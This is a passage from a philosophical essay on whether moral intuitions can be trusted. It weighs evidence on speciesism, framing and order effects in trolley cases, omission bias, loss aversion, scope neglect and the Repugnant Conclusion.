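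The blurred boundary is weak evidence that species is irrelevant. No precise moment separates childhood from adulthood either, but it often matters morally whether someone is a child. His evidence for persistence is indirect. He cites tests in which many people who reject racism are still quicker to pair black faces with negative words, but the tests concern race rather than species, and people can make such pairings quickly without any moral claim seeming true to them.

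Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that humans care about one another from a human point of view, and that for them, the fact that someone is human is reason enough to help. The preference doesn't depend on humans being important from the universe's point of view, since the universe doesn't have one. He thought racists were different because they seldom treat skin colour as reason enough and usually add false claims about intelligence or character. Williams also imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who decide that the world would be better without humans, and he thought it would be fair to ask a human who agreed with them which side he was on.

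Bruers could accept part of this. He says that a father who saves his own child from a burning house instead of someone else's child does not discriminate, as long as he would accept another parent doing the same. Humans might likewise be loyal to humans without thinking that humans have a higher status. But this kind of loyalty justifies much less than what people do to animals, since a father's loyalty to his own child does not permit him to farm other people's children.

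It also matters why people favour humans. Bruers proposes that they use human appearance as a quick sign of mental abilities such as rationality. If they really cared about those abilities, they could discover by their own standards that they had treated some animals wrongly. *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (Jaquet 2025) argues against this explanation, citing a study in which Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked people whether they would save a human or an alien with similar mental abilities. Only a third would toss a coin, and over half would save the human. When the alternative was an ape with similar abilities, 85 per cent would save the human. Jaquet thinks that people favour their own species and then cite intelligence to justify it. If he is right, the preference looks more like other prejudices than Williams allowed.

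The study does not show that the preference is mistaken, and some participants may have been expressing loyalty rather than a belief about moral status. Bruers therefore has to rely on impartiality. People who are more firmly committed to impartiality between species than to favouring humans have good reason to regard the preference as an illusion. Williams had no such commitment, so he was not inconsistent.

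### Moral heuristics

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Moral Heuristics* (2005) that many moral intuitions come from rules of thumb that usually work well but sometimes lead to mistakes. In one of his examples, people chose between two airbags. With one, the driver had a 2 per cent chance of dying in a serious accident. With the other, the chance was 1 per cent, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag itself would kill her. Many people preferred the airbag with the 2 per cent risk. They did so, Sunstein argued, because people condemn betrayals of trust and extend this attitude to safety devices, where it can increase their risk of death.

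Critics objected that nobody can call a moral intuition an error without assuming a moral theory. The airbag example largely avoids this objection, because people want an airbag in order to survive, and by that standard they chose badly. Sunstein's other examples are more controversial. He suggested that people who condemn a company for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the deaths it would prevent may be applying a sensible rule against knowingly causing death too broadly. Someone who thinks it is wrong to trade lives for money will reply that she is applying the rule correctly. Sunstein hoped to rely only on weak assumptions that people with different moral theories could accept, but this example depends on an assumption they dispute.

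Psychological explanations that sound neutral face the same difficulty. Bruers cites the psychologists Waldmann and Dieterich, who proposed that people focus on whatever the bystander acts on. People compare everyone the trolley might hit when he diverts it, but when he pushes the man, they focus on the man and give less weight to the five. Waldmann and Dieterich call this "intervention myopia", but this focus is short-sighted only if the five deserve more weight than people give them. Perhaps focusing on the man helps people notice that the bystander is wronging him.

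Accurate perceptions have causes too, so a cause discredits an intuition only if it would have produced that intuition even if the intuition were false. People can confirm this for the Müller-Lyer lines, which look unequal, by measuring them and finding that they are the same length.

### Invented cases

Mizrahi objects to the imagined cases that philosophers use to elicit intuitions. In one case, from Thomson, music lovers kidnap you and connect your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson expected her readers to find it outrageous that you should have to stay. Mizrahi points out that readers fill in the details. Someone who assumes that nine months in bed would ruin her may conclude that she can leave, while someone who assumes that she could easily spare the time may conclude that she has to stay. He argues that judging such a case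 is like judging the lines in an optical illusion, and that such judgments are unlikely to be right more than half the time.

He aims this argument at philosophers who defend intuition by comparing it to perception, but the comparison does not support such a strong conclusion. The Müller-Lyer figure misleads most viewers in the same direction, whereas readers of Thomson's violinist case reach different verdicts because they imagine different situations. Readers who disagree could each be right about the situation they have in mind. Their verdicts would then be poor evidence about Thomson's case, but not illusions.

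A philosopher could add details, such as that the music lovers will pay your wages. Mizrahi replies that there is no principled way to control how readers fill in the rest. However, most of the missing details, such as the colour of the hospital walls, make no difference to the verdict, and a researcher can ask readers what they assumed about the details that do. Readers who do not believe what the story tells them are a harder problem. In Footbridge, the man's body is certain to stop the trolley, but on a real bridge nobody could be sure of that. A reader who cannot put this doubt aside may be right that pushing a man who might die for nothing would be wrong, but her reaction would not be evidence about a case in which his death is certain to save five people.

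## Whether changes of wording and order show intuitions to be unreliable

Schelling's students reversed their judgment about a tax when he described the tax differently, and psychologists have found similar reversals in judgments about life and death. In these framing effects, judgments change although nothing morally relevant has changed. Philosophers who distrust intuitions find such effects useful because they can reveal a mistake without settling which moral theory is true. How far they discredit intuitions depends on how many judgments change in this way and whether those judgments resemble the ones philosophers rely on.

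### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72 per cent favoured A. Another group chose between Program C, under which 400 people would die, and Program D, which had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Program C has the same outcome as Program A, but only 22 per cent favoured it.

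This does not quite show that anyone made a moral mistake. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, so a participant could reasonably think the two programmes equally good and pick either. Tversky and Kahneman also asked which programme people favoured, not which was morally right. Some critics deny that the two versions convey the same information. For example, a reader might think that A will save at least 200 people and that under C at least 400 will die, in which case A is better than C.

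Trolley cases leave less room for misunderstanding. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half the participants read versions worded in terms of killing, and half read versions worded in terms of saving. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced their answers. In Switch, people were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one. Participants given either wording knew that if the lever was pulled, five people would live and one would die.

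*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. When different people read the positive and negative versions, their judgments differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. If a neutral description would have divided people evenly, a difference of that size would produce about 60 per cent support under one wording and 40 per cent under the other.

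The published studies probably exaggerate the effect, because small studies are more likely to be published if they find an effect. McDonald and colleagues noticed that few small studies reported weak effects, and that many results were only just statistically significant. When they estimated what the missing studies would have found, the average fell to 0.22, or a split of roughly 55 to 45, though nobody knows what the unpublished studies actually found.

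Most of this evidence also comes from a single story and its variations. Of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from variations on it, and only 36 from other scenarios. The average effect for the original problem was 0.55, while Tversky and Kahneman's own result works out at about 1.2 on the same scale. Their 72 and 22 per cent therefore show a much larger framing effect than is usual, even for their own problem.

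### Order, smells and the passing of a week

The order in which people consider cases can also affect their judgments. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton 2014) collects experiments on this. In one, by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, 94 per cent of people who considered Switch first thought it acceptable to turn the trolley, compared with 78 per cent of those who had already considered Footbridge. But in a second study by Petrinovich and O'Neill, order affected answers in one series of dilemmas and had no major effect in two others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found no sign that academic expertise reduces these effects.

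Psychologists once reported that a foul smell or a bitter drink made people's moral judgments harsher, but the evidence for this now looks weak. The reports seemed especially damaging to moral intuitions because the smell of a room has nothing to do with whether an act in a story is wrong. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined published and unpublished experiments on disgust and found a tiny effect at best, which publication bias might explain entirely. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts research on framing, which still looks solid, with research on priming, the influence of cues that people barely notice, where many well-known results have failed to replicate. Critics of intuition therefore have good evidence that wording and order affect moral judgments, but much weaker evidence that any passing cue can affect them.

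Moral judgments can also change when the question stays the same. In one experiment, 288 people, nearly all of them British, read six dilemmas and rated whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. They rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with only the characters' names changed. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean the first ratings predicted the second perfectly. Erik Helzer and colleagues found the same correlation in an earlier study.

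On average, 14 per cent of participants changed their minds, moving from one side of the scale to the other, for example from thinking the agent should sacrifice the one person to thinking she should not. The figure ranged from 8 to 20 per cent across the six dilemmas.

Such changes would be welcome if people had thought of good reasons for them, but most apparently had not. When the researchers asked a third time, people who had changed their answers once were more likely to change them again, which would be surprising if they had reasoned their way to a new view. Only about a fifth of the changes of verdict came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Some of the other changes may have been due to careless answers.

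The way people are asked can also affect their moral judgments. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) compared two acts. One directly killed one person to save many others, while the other killed one person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save only a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but as better when they judged them side by side. Across six studies with 719 participants, Landy and colleagues found this and two other reversals between ways of asking. They take these reversals to support the view that people sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot, as they do consumer preferences.

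Another possibility is that people find it hard to appreciate how much good an act does until they see a smaller benefit beside it. If so, the side-by-side judgment is better informed, and the reversal is a reason to prefer that judgment rather than to distrust both equally.

### The argument from framing

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the 2021 meta-analysis, had used framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism in 2008. In this debate, intuitionism is the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. In outline, his argument is:

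1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, then the intuitions are not justified unless other beliefs confirm them.
2. If moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. Therefore, moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified unless other beliefs confirm them.

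Sinnott-Armstrong treats intuitions as beliefs. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that many intuitionists regard them as seemings, and that the experiments cannot distinguish the two. This matters if people often have conflicting intuitions about the same case, as Knobe suspects. Killing the one and abandoning the five might both seem wrong to a woman whatever the wording, and the wording might affect only which reaction decides her answer. But she has to reach a verdict if she wants to know what to do, and the argument applies to that verdict.

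Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but objects to the second. A framing effect might change only one judgment in a thousand, which would hardly make the intuition unreliable. She thinks Sinnott-Armstrong has to show that the frame is sufficiently likely to determine the judgment, meaning that the person would have judged differently if the frame alone had changed.

Demaree-Cotton illustrates how to estimate this with an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron. Nick is selling a 1984 car and knows that a third of the cars made that year break down when they reach 50,000 miles. Kathy asks him which year's cars had the defect, and he lies and says 1983. Participants rated how immoral this was if Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Among those who considered the stranger first, 88 per cent rated the lie as worse if Kathy was a friend than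 if she was a stranger, compared with 66 per cent of those who considered the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers that there is a 22 per cent chance that someone's judgment would have been different in the other order, and a 78 per cent chance that it would have been the same.

Across the 30 statistically significant effects in Demaree-Cotton's survey, the average chance of making the same judgment when the wording or order changed was about 80 per cent. She left out the disease problem and the experiment on "kill" and "save" wordings because they asked people what to do rather than what was morally right. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief is not justified if it is reasonable to think it has a 45 per cent chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton thinks that 80 per cent is probably good enough for a belief to have some initial justification, and that Sinnott-Armstrong has not shown otherwise.

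### Who switches and who is wrong

McDonald and colleagues object that Demaree-Cotton left out many published studies, and that a difference between two groups does not show how likely a randomly chosen person is to change her judgment. Their second point is correct. The difference shows only how many more people switch in one direction than in the other. Some of Haidt and Baron's participants might have gone against the trend, judging the lie to a friend to be worse only if they considered the friend first. They would have cancelled out some of the people who switched in the usual direction. Both rows of this table fit the results:

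| Percentage who would judge the lie to a friend to be worse | In both orders | Only with the stranger first | Only with the friend first | In neither order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people switching | 66 | 22 | 0 | 12 |
| Most people switching | 54 | 34 | 12 | 0 |

In each row, the first two figures add up to 88, and the first and third add up to 66. So between 22 and 46 per cent of people would switch, and Demaree-Cotton's 78 per cent is the highest consistency the results allow. The upper limit is probably too pessimistic. It requires that every participant who considered the stranger first and saw no difference would have seen one in the other order, and there is no obvious reason why they all would.

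Researchers could narrow the range by giving both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that their results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments. Such results are easier to interpret if we know how often people change their answers when the frame stays the same. If 14 per cent reverse their verdicts within a week anyway, researchers should not attribute every reversal to the change of frame.

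If there is a single right answer to whether lying to a friend is worse, a person who switches is right in one order and wrong in the other. If the two orders are equally common, half of the switchers' judgments will be mistaken. Since 22 per cent of people switch, framing alone implies that at least 11 per cent of all the judgments are mistaken.

But people who never switch can be wrong too. In the first row, 66 per cent always think that the lie to a friend is worse and 12 per cent never do, and these groups cannot both be right. Averaged over the two orders, 77 per cent of the answers were that the lie to a friend is worse. So at least 23 per cent of the answers were mistaken, and 77 per cent were if the lie to a friend is not worse.

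Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that consistent judgments can be unreliable, because people can be consistently wrong. Demaree-Cotton's figure of 80 per cent measures how often a judgment would stay the same if the frame changed, not how often it is true.

The two sides disagree mainly about what the effects imply, and less about their size than their conclusions suggest. The uncorrected average effect of 0.50 in the meta-analysis corresponds to a difference of about 20 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided, which is also the average difference in Demaree-Cotton's survey. After correction for publication bias, the effects in the meta-analysis are smaller than those in her survey.

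### How much unreliability is too much

Joshua May argues that framing effects do not undermine moral beliefs because they change only a minority of judgments, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, criticise his estimates and argue that framing effects would be a problem for moral beliefs even if those estimates were right. In their 2021 meta-analysis, McDonald and colleagues explain that how much unreliability is acceptable depends on the stakes. An error rate that is tolerable in a thought experiment may be too high for a decision that could break up a family.

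This seems right about decisions, but an intuition can be evidence even if it is too weak to act on. In the earlier example, someone would find a claim intuitive with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, so the intuition raises her confidence from 50 to 67 per cent. Now suppose that in a fifth of cases the frame alone determines whether she finds the claim intuitive, and that she does in half of those cases. The probabilities become 0.74 and 0.42, and the intuition raises her confidence to 64 per cent. Even if this happened in 46 per cent of cases, the intuition would still raise her confidence to about 60 per cent.

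On these numbers, framing weakens the evidence but far from eliminates it. However, the numbers depend on the assumption that her reactions respond to the truth whenever the frame does not determine them, and framing experiments cannot test that assumption.

They also assume that only one frame affects each judgment. In ordinary life, someone may hear about a case in loaded words, just after a different case, from a person who wants her to agree. If three such influences each had an independent 20 per cent chance of reversing her judgment, the chance that none of them would reverse it would be only 51 per cent. Demaree-Cotton considers this worry and says she knows of no experiments on how frames combine. Their combined effect might be smaller than the calculation suggests, since they could influence mostly the same people or push in opposite directions.

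Some apparent frames may also be morally relevant. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz found that 90 per cent of people thought it permissible for a man called John to turn the trolley in Switch, but only 65 per cent thought so when the bystander was "you". Sinnott-Armstrong counts this as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton doubts this, because readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about John's. That may be so, but the story already fixes what will happen if the bystander pulls the lever, and it is not obvious why knowing more about the bystander should make the act less permissible.

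### Strong and weak intuitions

Counting how many people change their verdicts can miss an effect of framing. Andow points out that a frame could make someone's intuition much stronger or weaker without changing her verdict, and that moral theorists rely on the strength of intuitions as well as their content.

He imagines two people, John and Jane, who both have the intuitions that it is wrong to claim benefits one is not legally entitled to and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John's first intuition is strong and his second is weak, while Jane's are the other way round. They would give the same answers to yes-or-no questions, but they would probably design very different welfare systems.

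One of Andow's examples is an experiment in which Alex Wiegmann and colleagues asked people to rate trolley cases on a six-point scale. In one case, the only way to save five people is to open a trapdoor that drops another person onto the track. The average rating for opening the trapdoor was 3.24 when the series began with the case people generally found most acceptable, and 2.12 when it began with the one they found least acceptable. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3.5, so people were on average against opening the trapdoor in either order, but much more firmly when the least acceptable case came first.

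This example does not isolate the strength of people's intuitions. In one order, 52 per cent of people thought that Karl should not open the trapdoor, and in the other, 80 per cent did, so the lower average partly reflects more people opposing it. There were also only 25 people in each group. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to check whether ratings differed between the frames among people who gave the same verdict under both.

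Andow's general point doesn't depend on this experiment. In a dilemma, people feel pulled in both directions, so a small change in the strength of each pull can determine which theory they find more plausible. He suggests that the effects could last. For example, a philosophy student might attend a class on climate change every week straight after one on reproductive ethics. If this made her intuitions about future generations unusually weak, she might dismiss some arguments and choose to write about others, long after the effect had worn off. This is a conjecture about one student, but whole debates could be vulnerable in the same way if everyone reads the same influential, vividly worded paper.

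### Hard cases and easy cases

Demaree-Cotton also doubts that the experiments show much about moral intuitions in general. Most of them use strange dilemmas in which it is hard to see what is right. Research outside ethics suggests that framing effects become weaker or disappear when people have strong attitudes about the question or a personal stake in it. Russ Shafer-Landau has said that no change of wording or context would alter his belief that it is wrong to deliberately torture, humiliate and rape a child, and it is hard to imagine that he is mistaken.

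The trolley experiments suggest that an intuition's resistance to framing does not depend only on how many people share it. In Lanteri and colleagues' study, nearly everyone who considered Switch first accepted turning the trolley, but acceptance was 16 percentage points lower when Footbridge came first. Opinion on Footbridge was almost evenly divided, and order made no noticeable difference, with 46 per cent accepting pushing the man in one order and 48 per cent in the other. A widely shared intuition may therefore be weak, and people on both sides of a controversy may have firm views.

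Demaree-Cotton observes that framing might only ever make people more cautious about acts they would otherwise judge permissible, in which case it would not lead them to judge wrong acts permissible. But in Switch, caution means leaving five people to die, so this would reassure only someone who already thought that wrongly doing nothing was less serious than wrongly acting.

Some evidence suggests that judgments about dilemmas are no less stable than other moral judgments. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared them with answers to two questionnaires about morality in general, and found that all three sets of answers were about equally stable on three measures. This counts against the idea that dilemmas are uniquely difficult to judge. It does not show that people would waver about whether torturing a child is wrong, because such questionnaires mostly ask about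 matters on which people differ.

If framing effects are confined to difficult cases, they do not undermine most everyday moral beliefs. They could still be a serious problem for moral philosophy, since philosophers often use difficult cases to choose between theories that agree about the easy ones. Transplant is an exception, because the intuition about the surgeon is strong and widely shared. Switch is more typical of the cases philosophers argue about, and the order of presentation has repeatedly affected people's judgments about it.

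W. D. Ross could avoid much of this problem because he claimed self-evidence only for principles about what counts for or against an act, not for verdicts on dilemmas. Philip Stratton-Lake, a contemporary defender of Ross, finds it hard to imagine anyone denying that killing an innocent person counts against an act, whatever they thought of the act as a whole. He also doubts that the order of the cases would make any difference.

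Andow (2017) tested this prediction in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* In the first experiment, 199 people read a trolley case about either "you" or a woman called Abigail. They then rated whether the bystander's death counted against the act and whether the survival of the five counted in its favour. Andow found no evidence that the change of wording affected their ratings. He concluded that his experiments did not prove such intuitions resistant to framing, but that critics now had to produce evidence that framing does affect them.

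About a quarter of his participants did not agree that causing an innocent person's death counted against the act, which is a surprising and unwelcome result for intuitionists. In a second experiment, 204 people judged both Switch and Footbridge, and 17 per cent of them accepted that the death counted against the act in one case but not in the other.

Either many people reject a principle that Ross thought self-evident, or they misunderstood the question. The second explanation is quite plausible. Participants were less likely to agree that saving five lives counted in favour of the act when it involved pushing the man, although the same number of people survive in both cases. They may instead have been judging whether the act was justified overall. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about intuitions of moral relevance than it seems, and so is the encouraging result about framing.

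### Second thoughts

Most of the experiments record people's first answers, but philosophers usually reconsider theirs. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases and then had a chance to judge them again. At first, they gave inconsistent answers to 62 per cent of the pairs. In the second round, they fully resolved 46 per cent of these inconsistencies, reduced others and left 30 per cent unchanged.

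The figure of 62 per cent makes people look more inconsistent than they were. Participants answered on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted any difference within a pair as an inconsistency, even a difference of one point. The average difference was only about one point per pair, and it fell to about 0.6 after the second round. People therefore became more consistent overall, not only on the pairs where they had been inconsistent at first.

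People who saw the cases again one at a time fully resolved 38 per cent of their inconsistencies, while those who saw each pair on one screen resolved 52 per cent. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they were consistent did not clearly help further. People may be bad at spotting inconsistencies in their own answers. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found in two British samples that participants recognised inconsistency more readily in other people's judgments. This is one reason to discuss a difficult case with someone else.

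These results make framing effects look less persistent than the Müller-Lyer illusion, since many participants changed their answers once they saw the two cases together. But the experiment measured judgments, and participants may still have had their original reactions after correcting their answers. Some may also have matched their answers because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to.

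Even sincere consistency does not guarantee more accurate judgments. Suppose a woman calls an act permissible under one description and wrong under another. She can become consistent by calling it permissible both times or wrong both times, but if she chooses badly, she will go from being mistaken in one judgment to being mistaken in both. To choose well, she needs some reason to prefer one of the two judgments.

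### Whether a defence makes the justification inferential

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that intuitionism would not be saved even if someone showed that framing has only a small effect on a particular intuition. A person who knows about framing effects could then trust her intuition only because of what she believes about the experiments, so her justification would depend on an inference.

Demaree-Cotton replies that ruling out a defeater for a belief is different from supporting the belief. Suppose it seems to a woman that turning the trolley is wrong. From the belief that framing effects are weak, she can infer that her intuition is justified, but not that turning the trolley is wrong, since weak framing effects are equally compatible with its being permissible. If her moral belief is justified, its support must come from somewhere else, and the intuitionist can say that it comes from the intuition.

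Something similar happens with sight. A man sees a wall that looks red, then hears that a red lamp may be shining on it. He checks, and the lamp is off. He still believes that the wall is red because it looks red, and knowing that the lamp is off would not by itself tell him the wall's colour. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow also argue that Sinnott-Armstrong relies on a doubtful assumption about how defeat works.

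This seems a good defence of the claim that moral intuitions can justify beliefs without inference. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular intuition, because she still has to deal with the defeater. Whether or not her eventual justification counts as inferential, once she knows that order affects judgments about Switch, she should find out if it affected hers.

She can do part of this herself by describing the case first in terms of who would die and then in terms of who would live, returning to it another day, and considering it both before and after Footbridge. If turning the trolley seems wrong to her only straight after she has imagined pushing a man off a bridge, she should put little weight on that intuition. If her reaction to the surgeon stays the same through these changes, she has no reason to attribute it to the wording or the order. It could still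 come from her upbringing, which would be the same however she described the case.

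## Omissions, numbers, identified victims and luck

Moral judgments can change with wording, even though nearly everyone agrees that wording makes no moral difference. They also depend on features whose relevance people dispute: whether someone caused a harm or only let it happen, how many individuals it affected, whether the victim is identified, and how a risky act turned out. Psychologists often call these patterns biases, but some philosophers think they reflect moral truths.

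### The tennis player and the salad dressing

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player about to meet Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing. Either way, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins.

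Of the 57 students, 37 (65 per cent) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or tells them nothing, and 68 per cent thought saying nothing was less bad. The students saw the endings side by side and had to justify their ratings in writing, so these were not hasty reactions.

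*Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 participants, confirmed the result and extended it to people who read only one version. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs of publication bias.

The students usually explained their ratings by saying that John caused the stomach ache when he recommended the dressing, but didn't cause it, or caused it less, when he kept quiet. Cushman and Young (2011) propose that the pattern generally arises this way, with people first making non-moral judgments about cause and intention and then basing their moral judgments on them. Spranca and colleagues thought the causal judgment was irrelevant, because John could have prevented the stomach ache with one sentence,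 and what matters when someone is deciding what to do is whether another option would lead to a different outcome. They also cited Jonathan Bennett, who argued that the main difference between doing and allowing is that there are many more ways to move one's body while failing to warn Lendl than while recommending the dressing. It is hard to see why that difference should matter morally.

The distinction between acts and omissions is also convenient, because people who hold themselves responsible only for the harm they actively cause can ignore most of the suffering they could relieve. *The omission strategy* suggests that people choose omissions partly because others condemn them less.

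Some of the difference in the tennis story may have come from doubts about John's intentions. In a second experiment, John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of the 33 students who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, only 10 thought that recommending it was worse. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the drop from 65 per cent in the first to 30 per cent in the second does not measure the effect of intention alone. But it suggests that fewer people care about the distinction between acts and omissions than the first experiment implies.

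The evidence of error is clearest in a medical case. An infection has a 20 per cent chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment removes that risk but has a 15 per cent chance of causing the same damage. Students rated both options as a doctor, as a public health official and as the patient. In 19 of 144 comparisons, they preferred to do nothing, although this was more dangerous. When the researchers swapped the percentages, students preferred the more dangerous treatment in only 3 of 144. A patient who wants to avoid brain damage but chooses the 20 per cent risk has made a mistake by her own standards, as people did with Sunstein's airbags.

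However, her mistake does not show that John's silence was as bad as his recommendation, because she is choosing only for herself. Many defenders of the distinction are concerned with what people may do to each other. Warren Quinn argued that a person's life and body would not be his own if others could take them whenever that did more good. On this view, the young man in Transplant has a right not to be killed by the surgeon, which is stronger than any right the five patients have to her help. Spranca and colleagues accepted that people might judge better overall by honouring the distinction than by trying to do without it, but they doubted this.

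### Losses and missed gains

Quinn supported his view with two rescue cases adapted from Philippa Foot. In the first, rescuers can save either five people from drowning or one person somewhere else. In the second, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Saving the five seems right in the first case and wrong in the second, although in both cases five people live and one dies.

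In *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998), Tamara Horowitz argued that Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory can explain these intuitions. According to the theory, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. The person on the road will live if the rescuers stay at home, so his death counts as a loss. The one person in danger in the first case will die if they stay at home, so his death is only a missed gain. If a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size, killing the person on the road will seem twice as bad as failing to save the other. Dreisbach (2012), in *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, reports that Horowitz also denied that Quinn's reactions were moral intuitions at all.

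Kamm (2007), in *Intricate ethics*, acknowledged that someone could use Kahneman's work to argue that the distinction between harming and not aiding reduces to this suspect one. Her reply, according to *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, is that the two distinctions can come apart. It is easy to construct examples:

| | The victim loses something she has | The victim misses a gain |
|---|---|---|
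| Harming | A man poisons a healthy woman | A man destroys medicine that a doctor is bringing to cure a woman's blindness |
| Not aiding | A man lets a healthy swimmer drown | A man declines to pay for medicine that would cure a woman's blindness |

If people cared only about whether an outcome was a loss or a missed gain, letting the swimmer drown would seem as bad as the poisoning, and destroying the medicine would seem no worse than declining to pay for it. Most people would probably reject both claims.

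Horowitz could reply that the reference point is what would happen if the man were not there. Without him, the swimmer would drown anyway and the doctor would deliver the medicine, so the two distinctions would match again. But calling the moral difference "loss aversion" does not show that it is a mistake. A defender of Quinn could accept Horowitz's account as a description of the distinction he believes in, and hold that making someone worse off than she would have been without you is worse than failing to make her better off.

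Kamm also questioned the evidence that people's moral judgments track losses. In one of Kahneman's examples, a shop raises the price of snow shovels after a blizzard, and people think this is unfair. In another, a shop gets its shovels more cheaply and does not lower the price, and people think this is fair. Kahneman argued that people judge the cases differently because customers lose in the first but only miss a gain in the second. Kamm pointed out that only the first case has a blizzard. Without the blizzard, raising the price no longer seems clearly unfair, although customers lose just as much.

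Experiments also suggest that loss aversion is at most part of the explanation. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov varied the status quo separately from whether someone acted, and people always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that led to it. Spranca and colleagues similarly found that loss aversion did not explain why some students preferred the more dangerous omission.

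Even a complete psychological explanation might not settle the matter. In *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999), Mark van Roojen replied that Horowitz had misunderstood the role of higher-order reflection. Besides collecting reactions to cases, philosophers ask whether the feature they seem to be reacting to should matter. Someone who concludes that it should has a reason beyond the original reaction.

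### Two thousand birds

In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their households would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Some people read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The first group was therefore offering four cents a bird, and the third less than a twentieth of a cent.

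This pattern is called scope neglect. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that it arises because people picture a single bird soaked in oil and name a sum that matches how upsetting the picture is. Because the number of birds hardly changes the picture, it hardly changes the sum. If each bird matters, this is a bad way to decide how much to spend.

But the survey was a poor test of whether people think each bird matters. As the economist Michael Hanemann pointed out, respondents also read what share of the bird population would die. The shares were "much less than 1 per cent", "less than 1 per cent" and "about 2 per cent", so someone who cared about the population's survival could reasonably have regarded all three losses as small. Others may have offered what they thought was a fair contribution to a good cause. Nobody thinks a household should pay $8,000 for 200,000 birds merely because it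 would pay $80 for 2,000.

Richard Carson, another economist, reviewed later surveys in 1997 and reported that most of those that tested for scope found that people would pay more when more was on offer. Complete indifference to numbers is therefore unusual. Insufficient sensitivity is harder to rule out, because nobody knows how quickly payments ought to rise with the numbers.

### Populations too large to imagine

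Some philosophers have used the same weakness to defend Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that two trillion lives barely worth living could be better than ten billion excellent ones. John Broome argued in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that we should not trust intuitions about such populations, because nobody can intuitively grasp numbers that large. Michael Huemer agreed in 2008 and added that people are bad at seeing how very small amounts add up.

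This explanation fits the intuition well. If someone imagines two trillion people much as she imagines ten billion, she will compare the worlds as though they were about the same size and prefer the one with the happier people. She would prefer it whether or not the larger world was better.

Huemer also gave a direct argument, which uses three worlds:

| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare |
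|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | 100 million people at 3 | 300 million |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in A+ and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has higher total and average welfare and perfect equality. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. Repeating the argument with larger populations leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

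Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of these three intuitive steps. Huemer thinks the steps deserve more trust than the reaction against Z, partly because people can assess them as general principles without picturing a hundred million lives.

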